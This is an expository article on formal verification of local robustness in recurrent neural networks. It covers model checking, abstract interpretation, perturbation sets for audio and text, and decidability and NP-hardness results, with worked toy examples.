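# Model checking and abstract interpretation for the local robustness of recurrent neural networks

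## Recurrent networks as machines with states

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time. At each step it updates a vector of numbers called the hidden state, which is its only record of the earlier items. Engineers use these networks on speech, text, sensor readings and trajectories. As with other neural networks, a small, deliberate change to the input can make them give the wrong answer. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen et al., 2020) gives the example of a speech recogniser that classifies a recording of "stop" correctly but classifies a slightly altered version as "go".

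Testing can find failures of this kind but cannot rule them out, because there are far too many slightly altered recordings to try. Formal verification aims to prove that there are none. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes the general procedure, in which the system and the requirement are written mathematically and an algorithm determines whether the system meets the requirement. We cannot write the requirement that a classifier's answers be correct, because nobody can define a spoken "stop" in a formula. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) makes the same point about recognising cats. Robustness can be specified without such a definition, because it only compares the network's answer on one input with its answers on slightly different inputs.

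### The plain cell and the LSTM

The simplest recurrent network, which Bollig introduces under the name Elman network, applies one formula at every step:

$$h_t = \sigma(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the frame, the input vector at step $t$, and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the step before. The matrices $W_h$ and $W_x$ and the vector $b$ hold the trained weights, which are the same at every step. The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately. Common choices are ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and tanh, which maps it into the range from −1 to 1. The number that goes into $\sigma$ is the neuron's pre-activation. The first step starts from a fixed vector $h_0$.

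A sequence classifier runs this cell over all $T$ frames and computes one score per class from the last hidden state alone, $y = W_y h_T + b_y$. It predicts the class with the highest score. Many networks also turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax function, which preserves their order and so does not change the predicted class.

A toy network makes this concrete. Let each frame be a single number and the hidden state a pair $(p, q)$ that starts at $(0, 0)$, with

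$$p_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(p_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad q_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(p_{t-1})$$

The hidden state is $(p, q)$, where $p$ adds up the frames and $q$ holds the previous total. Class A has the score $p$ and class B has the score $q + 0.5$. On the sequence 1, 1, 1, the hidden state goes through $(1, 0)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(3, 2)$. The final scores are 3 for A and 2.5 for B, so the network outputs A with a margin of 0.5.

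Most practical recurrent networks use a more elaborate cell. Ryou and colleagues called the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, the most widely used form in 2020. It carries two vectors from step to step, the hidden state $h_t$ and a cell state $c_t$. In the column notation used above, with $[x_t; h_{t-1}]$ for the frame stacked on the old hidden state, their equations are:

$$f_t = \mathrm{sig}(W_f [x_t; h_{t-1}] + b_f)$$
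$$i_t = \mathrm{sig}(W_i [x_t; h_{t-1}] + b_i)$$
$$o_t = \mathrm{sig}(W_o [x_t; h_{t-1}] + b_o)$$
$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_c [x_t; h_{t-1}] + b_c)$$
$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and "sig" is the sigmoid. The vectors $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are the gates, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. An entry near 0 blocks a coordinate, and an entry near 1 lets it through. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), the forget gate $f_t$ determines how much of the old cell state survives, the input gate $i_t$ determines how much of the new content, the candidate $\tilde{c}_t$, enters the cell state, and the output gate $o_t$ determines how much the cell state influences the output at this step. Where a forget entry is 1 and the matching input entry is 0, a number in the cell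 state passes to the next step unchanged, which is how an LSTM can retain information over a long stretch of input. The $\odot$ operation is awkward for a verifier because it multiplies varying quantities by one another, which the plain cell never does.

### The network as a transition system

A transition system is a set of states, a starting state and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input. A recurrent network is already a transition system. Its states are the possible hidden states (for an LSTM, the pairs of hidden state and cell state), its inputs are the frames, its starting state is $h_0$ and its rule is the cell. Each state has a label, the class the network would predict if the sequence ended there. Bollig recommends this view and calls the network an "(infinite) automaton".

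Given a frame, the network has exactly one next state. All the uncertainty comes from the frames. If the first frame may be any vector close to the recorded one, the system may move to any of a whole region of hidden states, and from each of those it can move on in many ways again. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write this as a recursion on sets. Start from $H_0 = \{h_0\}$, let $X_t$ be the set of frames allowed at step $t$, and put

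$$H_t = \{\, f(h, x) : h \in H_{t-1},\ x \in X_t \,\}$$

where $f$ is the cell. The classifier is robust on this input if every state in $H_T$ gives a positive margin, that is, if the original class still has the highest score. The recursion is exact only when each frame varies independently of the others; other perturbation sets, which the next section defines, need more care. And because $X_t$ differs from step to step, the state of the system strictly has to include the step number as well.

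The number of states depends on whether the numbers in the hidden state are treated as real numbers or as the finite-precision values a computer stores. If they are real numbers, the system has infinitely many states, and no algorithm can settle some questions about its runs. If each is stored in 32 bits, a hidden state of $n$ numbers has at most $2^{32n}$ values, so exhaustive search could in principle answer questions about runs. In practice there are usually too many states to search, since even a single neuron allows over four billion values. Most verification methods treat the numbers as real, so their proofs cover the program that actually runs only if they also allow for rounding.

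### Unrolling

When the length of the sequence is fixed, the loop can go. For three frames the whole computation is

$$h_1 = \sigma(W_h h_0 + W_x x_1 + b)$$
$$h_2 = \sigma(W_h h_1 + W_x x_2 + b)$$
$$h_3 = \sigma(W_h h_2 + W_x x_3 + b)$$
$$y = W_y h_3 + b_y$$

This is an ordinary feed-forward network with three hidden layers, except that each layer receives its own frame and all the layers share the same weights. Albarghouthi draws the same picture for length 3 and explains that it works because the number of passes through the loop equals the length of the input. That number is therefore known before running anything, which is not true of loops in programs generally.

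Unrolling makes the many methods for feed-forward networks available, but it produces a larger network. A network with 64 hidden neurons and a sequence of 100 frames unrolls into 6,400 activation functions in a chain 100 layers deep. *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks* (Liang, Liu et al., 2024) argues that methods specific to feed-forward networks do not carry over, because each step in the unrolled network still depends on the one before. That seems too strong, since the unrolled network computes exactly the same function, and Marzari and Marchesini cite earlier work that verified recurrent networks this way. They also report that the computation this work requires grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the objection holds if it is about the amount of computation.

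### Model checking

Model checking determines whether every run of a transition system satisfies a stated property and, if not, produces a run that violates it. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) trace the method in *Model Checking* to the early 1980s, when Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Queille and Sifakis in France independently developed essentially the same method for concurrent systems. The user states the property in a temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", and an algorithm searches the graph of states. For one standard logic, the running time is proportional to the number of states times the length of the formula.

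Searching every state becomes impractical as a system grows, because the number of states can grow exponentially. A counter with $n$ bits, for example, has $2^n$ states. Clarke and colleagues call this growth the state explosion and consider it the major problem of the field. They put the limit of plain state-by-state search at about a million states. In a talk on the same problem, titled *Model Checking*, Clarke described model checking as a technique for systems that are finite-state or have finite-state abstractions. A recurrent network over the real numbers is not finite-state, so a model checker for such networks has to work with whole regions of hidden states at once or replace the network with something smaller.

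The robustness property is that the label after step $T$ is still the original class. A failing run is a specific altered sequence that anyone can feed to the network to confirm that the class changes. Liang and colleagues allow richer properties, which combine a condition on the input sequence, the network, a condition on the output sequence, and a bound on the length. They distinguish the qualitative question of whether all permitted inputs lead to a permitted output from the quantitative question of what proportion do.

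Bounded model checking explores only the first steps of each run, and *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* criticizes it for missing errors that occur later. This criticism does not apply to a claim about one sequence of length $T$, because the claim also ends at step $T$, but it does apply when the guarantee must cover sequences of every length.

### Abstract interpretation

The sets $H_t$ usually have shapes too complicated to compute. Abstract interpretation replaces each set with a simple shape that contains it, such as a box, and carries that shape through the computation. If every point of the final shape is safe, so is every state the network can reach. Cousot and Cousot introduced abstract interpretation in 1977. Their *Basic Concepts of Abstract Interpretation* describes it as a theory of approximating mathematical structures and demonstrates it on the reachable states of transition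 systems.

With boxes, the lower bound of a weighted sum uses the lower end of each input with a positive weight and the upper end of each input with a negative weight. The upper bound uses the opposite ends. The bounds of an increasing function, such as ReLU, tanh or the sigmoid, are its values at the two ends of the input interval. Albarghouthi shows that each rule covers every value the operation can produce, and that chaining such rules preserves this property.

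In the toy network, let each of the three frames vary by up to 0.05 around 1. Then $p_1$ lies in $[0.95, 1.05]$, $p_2$ in $[1.9, 2.1]$ and $p_3$ in $[2.85, 3.15]$. Since $q_3$ equals $p_2$, it also lies in $[1.9, 2.1]$. Class A scores at least 2.85 and class B at most 2.6, so no allowed change can alter the class.

The network is still robust when the frames vary by up to 0.2, but the same rules cannot prove it. They give class A a score of at least 2.4 and class B a score of at most 2.9. The difference $p_3 - q_3$ is the last frame, so class A wins whenever the last frame exceeds 0.5, and here it is always at least 0.8. The proof fails because the box includes the corner $(2.4, 2.4)$, a hidden state that no allowed input produces. If $p_3$ is 2.4, all three frames must be 0.8, so $q_3$ is 1.6.

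Each of the two intervals is exact, but the box cannot express the link between them. Albarghouthi's smallest example is a network that adds $x$ to $-x$. The answer is always 0, but for $x$ between 0 and 1 the box method returns $[-1, 1]$. In the toy network, the loss of precision grows with the length of the sequence. For a sequence of $T$ ones, boxes prove robustness only up to a radius of $0.5/(2T-1)$, which is 0.1 for three frames and about 0.026 for ten, while the true limit stays at 0.5. Trained networks have a second source of error, the enclosure of each activation function. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) describes how this error passes through the recurrent weights into all later steps. Much of the work on recurrent networks consists of finding shapes that lose less precision than boxes without requiring too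 much computation.

### What a verifier's answer means

A verifier can return three answers. "Verified" means that no sequence in the perturbation set changes the predicted class. This result applies only to one input and one radius, and the predicted class may still be wrong. "Falsified" means that the verifier has found an altered sequence that does change the class. In the toy network with a radius of 0.6, for example, the sequence 1, 1, 0.4 changes the class to B, which scores 2.5 against 2.4 for A. "Unknown" means that the verifier found neither a proof nor a failing sequence, as with boxes at a radius of 0.2, so the input may or may not be robust.

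*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) gives the two standard criteria for judging verifiers. A verifier is sound if its proofs are valid and its counterexamples genuine. It is complete if, for any network, it produces a proof or a counterexample in finite time, however long that takes. For robustness, a sound verifier never declares a non-robust input robust, and a complete one always proves robustness where it holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound.

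Lin and Hong's program returns only "Verified" or "Unknown", and it returns "Unknown" both for inputs that are not robust and for robust inputs that it cannot prove robust. The percentage of inputs that a sound verifier certifies is therefore a lower bound on the percentage that are robust. Lin and Hong call a robust input without a proof a false negative, while *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* would call it a false alarm, or false positive.

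Some methods give up strict soundness. *NLP Verification* (2024) notes that a probabilistic verifier may wrongly return "true", typically with a probability of 0.01%. Others use an invariant or an extracted automaton. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) looks for an invariant, a set of hidden states that contains the starting state and that the network cannot leave on any allowed input. This reduces the recurrent problem to non-recurrent ones. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extracts a DFA, a machine with finitely many states that accepts or rejects strings, and uses it in place of the correct automaton when that is unknown.

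| Kind of evidence | What a positive result guarantees | What a negative result means |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems about classes of networks | An algorithm exists that answers the question for every network in the class | No algorithm answers it for the whole class, though single networks may be easy |
| Exact analysis at a fixed length | The input is robust | A genuine failing sequence, or no answer if time runs out |
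| Proofs from over-approximation | The input is robust | Unknown |
| Proofs by invariant | The property holds at every step, however long the sequence | Unknown |
| Learned automata | The property holds for the automaton, and for the network only where the two agree | A candidate failing string, to confirm by running the network |
| Sampling | Failures are rarer than a stated bound, at a stated confidence | A genuine failing sequence, if the samples are allowed inputs |

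## What local robustness means for a sequence classifier

Let $X_0$ be a sequence of $T$ frames, let $F_i(X)$ be the score of class $i$ on a sequence $X$, and let $j$ be the class with the highest score on $X_0$. The margin of any sequence $X$ is

$$m(X) = F_j(X) - \max_{i \neq j} F_i(X)$$

The network is locally robust at $X_0$, for a perturbation set $P(X_0)$ that includes $X_0$ itself, if

$$m(X) > 0 \quad \text{for every } X \in P(X_0)$$

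The class $j$ stays fixed at the original prediction, so a negative margin means that another class now scores higher. A tie counts as a failure. In practice, a verifier tries to prove $F_j - F_i > 0$ for each other class $i$ separately. Ryou and colleagues bound this difference directly, while Lin and Hong check whether a lower bound on $F_j$ exceeds an upper bound on $F_i$. Their check can fail on a robust input, as the boxes did for the toy network, because the two bounds may come from different sequences.

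The user has to choose the set $P(X_0)$, while the network and the input determine everything else in this definition. A larger set gives a stronger guarantee that is harder to prove.

### Changes to numerical frames

Much of the work on recurrent networks uses a ball around each frame, as Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, did for one of the first verifiers of LSTMs:

$$P_{\text{each}} = \{X : \|x_t - x_{0,t}\|_p \leq \varepsilon \text{ for every } t\}$$

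The subscript $p$ selects the norm. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, and the $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change. Ko and colleagues compare this kind of perturbation to camera noise, which affects every frame about equally.

Another choice is to treat the whole sequence as one long vector and require $\|X - X_0\|_p \leq \varepsilon$. The frames then share a budget, and a large change to one leaves less for the others. Call this set $P_{\text{total}}$. A third set, $P_{\text{one}}$, lets a single frame change by up to $\varepsilon$, at any position, and holds the rest fixed. For the same norm and the same $\varepsilon$,

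$$P_{\text{one}} \subseteq P_{\text{total}} \subseteq P_{\text{each}}$$

so a certificate for $P_{\text{each}}$ covers the other two. Under the $L_\infty$ norm $P_{\text{total}}$ and $P_{\text{each}}$ are the same set.

A radius means little unless we know which perturbation set it belongs to, because the limit can differ greatly between sets. Suppose the running total $p$ from the toy network is the score of class A, and class B has a fixed score of 2.5. On the sequence 1, 1, 1 the margin is 0.5. If only one frame may change, the answer holds for any radius below 0.5. With a shared $L_2$ budget, the worst case spreads the change evenly, and the limit falls to $0.5/\sqrt{3}$, about 0.29. If every frame may change by up to the radius, the limit is $0.5/3$, about 0.17. For 100 frames and the same margin, the three limits are 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005.

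Ko and colleagues argue for studying changes to single frames in text, because the least noticeable attack on a sentence changes the fewest words. Their method can also bound changes to a chosen part of the sequence. In *RNN-Guard*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023) reply that practical attacks usually keep changing words until the predicted class changes. They prove that robustness to changes in all frames implies robustness to changes in one, but not the reverse.

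They also measured how much the distinction matters for trained networks. They turned two earlier one-frame verifiers, one of them POPQORN, into training methods and tested the resulting text classifiers, which had 32 or 64 hidden neurons, against changes to all frames. At most 5.52% of test inputs could be certified. Loose bounds could explain such a low share, so their attack results are more informative. On film reviews, a plain 32-neuron network trained with the POPQORN method was fragile. It kept the correct answer under attack on 4.45% of the test reviews, compared with 26.46% for ordinary training. The 32-neuron LSTM trained the same way kept the correct answer under attack on 38.91% of the reviews, and the verifier certified 0.97%. For about 38% of the reviews, they found neither a proof nor a failing sequence.

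Of these sets, only $P_{\text{each}}$ lets the frames vary independently, as the recursion on sets of hidden states requires. For $P_{\text{one}}$, a verifier can run the recursion $T$ times, once for each position of the changed frame. For a shared $L_2$ budget it can add to the state the amount already spent,

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + \|x_t - x_{0,t}\|_2^2$$

and admit only frames that keep $s_t$ at or below $\varepsilon^2$. A verifier that ignores the budget and uses $P_{\text{each}}$ is still sound, but it will certify fewer inputs.

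Real disturbances are often more regular than any of these sets requires. A miscalibrated sensor adds the same offset to every frame, whereas $P_{\text{each}}$ also includes noise that jumps up and down at every step. Lin and Hong acknowledge that noise correlated over time could change their results.

### Sound recordings

A speech classifier usually reads features that a program has computed from the recording, so the user can bound either the recording or the features. Ryou and colleagues bound the recording. Every sample of the waveform $s$ may change by up to the same amount, which they express in decibels relative to the loudest sample:

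$$\text{perturbation in dB} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |s_i|}$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to sample $i$. The perturbations tested on recordings of spoken digits were very quiet, with levels from −90 dB to −70 dB. At −90 dB the change is at most about 1/31,600 of the peak, and at −70 dB about 1/3,160. In a 16-bit recording that uses the full range, these limits are roughly one and ten times the smallest step the format can store.

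The program then cuts the waveform into frames of 256 samples, starting a new one every 200 samples. Neighbouring frames overlap by 56 samples, so changing a shared sample alters two frames. Within each frame, the program reduces the imbalance between low and high frequencies, fades out the edges, applies a Fourier transform and squares the result. It then adds up the energy in each of ten frequency bands and takes the logarithm of each sum. The logarithm magnifies changes in quiet bands. Adding 0.01 to an energy of 0.01 raises its natural logarithm by 0.69, compared with 0.0001 for an energy of 100.

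Robustness within a ball around the features and robustness to bounded changes in the waveform are separate claims, and in general neither implies the other. The ball allows the same change in a loud frequency band as in a quiet one, but a faint noise can barely change the loud band and may push a nearly silent one outside the ball. To prove robustness to waveform changes, a verifier has to bound the feature computation as well as the network.

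### Words and characters

Text has no small changes in this sense, because changing a word means replacing it with another word. The network looks up each word in a table to get its embedding, which is a vector of numbers.

In an early attack on recurrent networks, *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), the target was an LSTM trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The attack unrolled the network and computed how its output responds to each coordinate of each word's embedding, which gives a direction that makes the current class less likely. Only the 10,000 words in the dictionary have embeddings, so the attack could not move a word's embedding freely in that direction. Instead, it substituted the dictionary word that lay most nearly in that direction and repeated the process until the class changed.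 It changed the class of all 2,000 training reviews, replacing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. In one negative review, it replaced the opening "I" to give "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night."

The result showed that recurrent networks are vulnerable to such attacks, but the perturbation set was very broad. Any word could replace any other, even if the resulting text was ungrammatical. Nine arbitrary substitutions might well change a human reader's opinion of a review too. The attack also used the training reviews, which the network classified with 100% accuracy, compared with 78.21% for test reviews.

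Later attacks restrict the changes more. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) sorts them by whether they alter characters, words or whole sentences. DeepWordBug finds the most influential words and misspells them, within a limit on edit distance. TextFooler replaces influential words with synonyms until the class changes. Even extra full stops and spaces lowered the scores that Google's Perspective service gave to toxic comments. A spell-checker catches many of the character changes, so they matter less if one runs before the classifier.

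For a verifier, the easiest perturbation set for text is a ball around each word's embedding, because it has the same form as the ball around a numerical frame. But almost every point in the ball corresponds to no word. If the ball is large, the proof can fail because of one of these points even though the network is robust to every real substitution. If the ball is small, it may contain no word but the original, so the certificate covers no other sentence.

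*NLP Verification* examines this problem, the embedding gap, for classifiers that read one vector per sentence. Smaller balls were easier to verify but contained fewer unseen sentences. Boxes enclosing a sentence and its rephrasings were easier to verify and contained more unseen sentences. A region can also contain sentences that belong to another class. Asked to rephrase a question about whether the user was talking to a human, a language model produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer about the speaker's identity. If its embedding falls inside the verified region, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will assign it the wrong class.

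The alternative is to list the permitted changes. Suppose a sentence has 20 words, each word has 8 permitted substitutes, and at most 2 words may change. There is 1 sentence with no change, $20 \times 8 = 160$ with one change, and $\binom{20}{2} \times 8^2 = 190 \times 64 = 12{,}160$ with two, for a total of 12,321. A program can get an exact answer by running the network on all of them. It cannot run the network on every point in a ball of real vectors, because there are infinitely many.

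Enumeration soon takes too much computation, though. The same sentence has 596,001 variants with up to three changes, and $9^{20}$, about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$, with no limit on the number of changes. A later section covers the methods for word edits that larger sets require.

### Changes in length and timing

Insertions and deletions change the length of the sequence, so the usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. A 20-word sentence has at most 20 variants with one word deleted, but about 210,000 with one word inserted from a 10,000-word dictionary.

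A single deletion also moves every later item one step earlier. Removing the first item from 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5 gives 5, 0, 5, 0, 5. The edit distance is 1, but every remaining position differs from the original by 5. For the same reason, a ball around each frame does not usually cover a recording that starts slightly late or a speaker who talks faster. The user can add a few specific delays to the perturbation set and verify each separately, but continuous changes of speed need their own perturbation set.

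| Perturbation set | What may change | Size | Examples outside the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball around each frame | Every frame, independently, by up to ε | Infinite | Delays, missing frames |
| Shared budget | Any frames, by up to ε in total | Infinite | Small changes to many frames that together exceed ε |
| One frame | A single frame, by up to ε | Infinite | Any change to two frames |
| Waveform bound | Every audio sample, up to a level in decibels | Infinite if samples are real numbers | Louder noise, faster speech |
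| Word substitutions | Up to k words, from a list of substitutes | Finite | Unlisted synonyms, new word order |
| Edit distance | Up to k insertions, deletions or substitutions | Finite for a fixed vocabulary | Rephrasings that need more edits |

### Classifiers that answer at every step

Some networks output a class after every frame, for example to raise an alarm while a signal is still arriving. For these networks, we define a margin $m_t$ for each step $t$, measured against the original class $j_t$ at that step. Robustness then means that $m_t(X) > 0$ for every $t$ and every $X$ in the perturbation set. The section on exact analysis uses temporal logic, which can express this condition with the operator "always".

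This is a stronger requirement than robustness of the final answer. In the original toy network, where class B scores $q + 0.5$, changing the first frame of 1, 1, 1 to 0.4 changes the first answer to B, because after one step A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.5. The final answer is still A, because after three steps A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.9.

For an alarm, requiring the same answer at every step may be too strict, since a delay of one frame is often harmless. The user could require only that the alarm comes within a few steps of its original time. Lin and Hong leave streaming classifiers and properties of such events to future work. If the perturbation also changes the sequence's length, the user must specify which new steps correspond to which old ones.

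Networks that output numbers at every step have no margin. Papernot and colleagues count an attack on such a network as successful if it brings the output within a distance $\Delta$ of a sequence the attacker has chosen. The matching robustness claim is that the output stays within some distance of the original. They demonstrated the attack on artificial ten-step sequences, where large changes to two of the 50 input values altered two chosen outputs, but they gave no success rate.

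### Correct answers and inputs outside the set

A robust answer may still be wrong. For example, a network that outputs the same class for every input is perfectly robust. Papers differ in whether they count misclassified inputs. Ryou and colleagues test only inputs that the network classifies correctly, while Lin and Hong take the first 50 inputs of each dataset, whether or not they are classified correctly, and check whether the predicted class can change. Their percentages are therefore not directly comparable. The spoken-digit classifier of Ryou and colleagues was 83.6% accurate, so even a 100% certification rate would mean that only 83.6% of all recordings were both correctly classified and certified.

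A small change to a sequence can also change its correct label, in which case the classifier's answer should change too. Wang and colleagues study strings of 0s and 1s under simple grammars, one of which accepts a string only if it has an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. Any single edit to an accepted string makes it unacceptable, so a network that gives the same answer after the edit must be wrong about one of the two strings. They therefore use an automaton to find the correct label of each changed string, and count the string as a failure only if that label is the same as the original's. Natural language has no such automaton. *NLP Verification* leaves negation out of its changes to medical questions, because "no pain when straightening knee" may need a different label from the original.

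Each certificate covers only one input, so certifying 90 of 100 test recordings doesn't prove that the network is robust on the next one. Wang and colleagues distinguish local robustness from equivalence, which requires the network to agree with the correct automaton on every string. Proving equivalence would cover all inputs, but it requires a complete description of the right answers.

Many harmless changes to a certified input can fall outside the set that the certificate covers. For example, "How long will I be contagious?" and "Will I be contagious for long?" mean nearly the same thing but are four word edits apart, so a certificate for one that allows at most two edits does not cover the other.

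## Theorems on what can be decided about a recurrent network

A question about networks is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every network. Whether robustness is decidable depends on the activation function, how long the sequences may be, and whether the numbers in the hidden state have a fixed number of bits.

### A Turing machine inside a network

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that can run any program. Its control unit has finitely many states and reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that recurrent networks with rational weights can simulate every Turing machine. Their activation function leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, raises negative numbers to 0 and lowers numbers above 1 to 1. Since it equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z-1)$,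 two ReLU neurons can replace each of their neurons.

The network has a fixed number of neurons, so the contents of the tape have to fit into a few numbers. Cut the tape at the machine's current position. Each half is then a stack, a list that the machine reads and changes only at the top. To move one cell to the right, the machine takes the top symbol off the right stack and puts it on the left one. Siegelmann and Sontag store a stack of 0s and 1s as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The stack 1, 0, 1, listed from the top, becomes

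$$q = \frac{3}{4} + \frac{1}{16} + \frac{3}{64} = \frac{55}{64}$$

Every stack operation is now a weighted sum, followed where necessary by the activation function $\sigma$:

| Operation | Formula | Result for $q = 55/64$ |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top symbol | $\sigma(4q - 2)$ | 1 |
| Test for a non-empty stack | $\sigma(4q)$ | 1 |
| Add the symbol $s$ on top | $q/4 + s/2 + 1/4$ | $119/256$ for $s = 0$ |
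| Remove the top symbol $s$ | $4q - 2s - 1$ | $7/16$, the stack 0, 1 |

Writing the stack as a base 4 fraction, with the digit 1 for 0 and the digit 3 for 1, lets the network read the top symbol with a continuous function. A stack with 0 on top gives a fraction of at most 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top gives at least 3/4, so the function can rise from 0 to 1 between these values. Ordinary binary fractions would not work, because 0.0111… and 0.1 are the same number although their first digits differ. Reading the first digit would require a function that jumps, and these networks compute only continuous functions.

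The control unit also has to choose which operation to apply. Multiplying the stack by a control signal would do this, but a plain cell cannot multiply two of its own values. Siegelmann and Sontag instead use large negative terms to switch off the unwanted operation. If the signal $c$ is 1 to remove the top symbol and 0 to leave the stack alone, the update is

$$q' = \sigma(4q - 2s + 3c - 4) + \sigma(q - c)$$

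For $c = 0$, the first term is 0 and the second is $q$. For $c = 1$, the first term is $4q - 2s - 1$ and the second is 0.

In *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (1991), Siegelmann and Sontag gave an earlier proof using stacks that store only a count. They estimated that a network able to run any program would need fewer than 100,000 neurons. The version with two-symbol stacks needs 1,058 neurons and takes about four network steps for each step of the machine it simulates.

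### Reachability without a time limit

Reachability over unlimited time is undecidable: no algorithm can determine, for every recurrent network, whether a chosen neuron ever outputs 1. The proof uses the halting problem. Given any program, we can build a network that simulates it, with a neuron that outputs 1 when the program stops. An algorithm that decided reachability would also determine whether any program ever stops, which is impossible because the halting problem is undecidable. Running the network will eventually show a 1 if the neuron ever outputs one, but it cannot confirm that the neuron never will.

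This construction lets the network keep computing after its input has ended. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, object that language classifiers instead take one step per item and answer when the items run out. The objection is fair, but undecidability also holds for networks that work this way. Bollig proves that no algorithm can determine, for every ReLU network that reads strings over a finite alphabet, whether it accepts at least one string.

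His proof uses probabilistic automata, finite-state machines that choose their next state at random. Each letter has its own matrix of transition probabilities, and no algorithm can determine whether some string leads to an accepting state with probability at least 1/2. The network's hidden state simulates such a machine by holding the probability of being in each of the machine's states. A plain cell has only one recurrent matrix $W_h$, so Bollig makes a copy of every state for each letter, which can be entered only on that letter, and puts all the transition probabilities into $W_h$. When the network reads a letter, the input adds −1 to the pre-activations of all copies that belong to other letters. Since no probability exceeds 1, ReLU sets these copies to 0, and the remaining entries are the new probabilities. Robustness is therefore undecidable if the perturbation set allows any number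 of edits of any kind, because the set then contains every string.

A verifier usually starts from a box rather than a single encoded tape, and the older constructions left open whether reachability from a box is decidable. Most points in a box have some base-4 digit other than 1 or 3, so they encode no tape, and those constructions don't specify what the network does with them. A preprocessing step can't fix this, because no continuous function can turn the points of a box into different valid encodings. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that reachability from a box is also undecidable. They used a ReLU network that is four neurons wide, has many layers, and takes its output as its next input. Three of its four numbers run the Turing machine. The fourth starts at 0 and rises permanently as soon as the machine reads an invalid digit. If the target region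 requires the fourth number to be 0, only genuine computations can reach it.

The problem may well be easier for trained networks. The simulation multiplies part of the state by 4 whenever it moves along the tape, and a network that never increases the distance between two states cannot do this. Bournez and colleagues expect the problem to be easier for such networks but have not proved it.

### A fixed length makes the question decidable

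Local robustness concerns one sequence of known length $T$, so the results above don't settle whether it can be decided. With $n$ hidden ReLU neurons, the unrolled network has $nT$ activation functions, each of which either passes its pre-activation through or outputs 0. Once we fix which of the two each one does, the scores are linear functions of the frames, and the conditions for those choices are linear inequalities. If linear inequalities also define the perturbation set, as they do for a ball in the $L_\infty$ norm, a linear program can determine whether any allowed sequence satisfying those conditions gives another class at least the original class's score. There are $2^{nT}$ combinations to check, and the network is robust around the original sequence if none of them yields such a sequence.

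The toy network from the first section has two neurons and three frames, so it has six activation functions and 64 combinations. When the frames vary by up to 0.2 around 1, no pre-activation is ever negative, so a single combination covers every allowed sequence. Solving one linear program shows that the margin, $x_3 - 0.5$, is at least 0.3, which proves the robustness that boxes failed to prove.

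Bollig shows more generally that every statement built from ReLU networks, linear inequalities, "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists" is decidable. A ball in the $L_2$ norm adds a quadratic inequality, but an algorithm still exists because Tarski showed that statements about real numbers with addition and multiplication are decidable.

Checking $2^{nT}$ combinations is infeasible for all but tiny networks. With 64 neurons and 100 frames, there are $2^{6400}$ combinations. The next section covers algorithms that avoid checking most of them.

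### NP-hardness

No algorithm is likely to decide reachability quickly for every network. A problem is in NP if each "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, and no known algorithm solves such a problem quickly in every case. Katz and colleagues (2017) showed that reachability in ReLU networks without a loop is NP-complete, as *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) recounts. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

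The proof translates logical formulas into networks. A formula such as "($X_1$ or $X_2$ or not $X_3$) and …" has $m$ variables and several bracketed clauses. Deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true is a standard NP-complete problem. A small change to the construction, which Bollig presents in detail, turns this problem into a question about the local robustness of a plain recurrent cell that reads one frame.

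Let the frame have one coordinate per variable, each equal to 0.5, and let every coordinate vary by up to 0.5. The value 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The clause above gets the neuron

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2 - (1 - x_3))$$

which, for values of 0 and 1, outputs 0 exactly when the clause is true. Each variable gets two neurons, whose sum is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x_i) = |x_i - 0.5|$$

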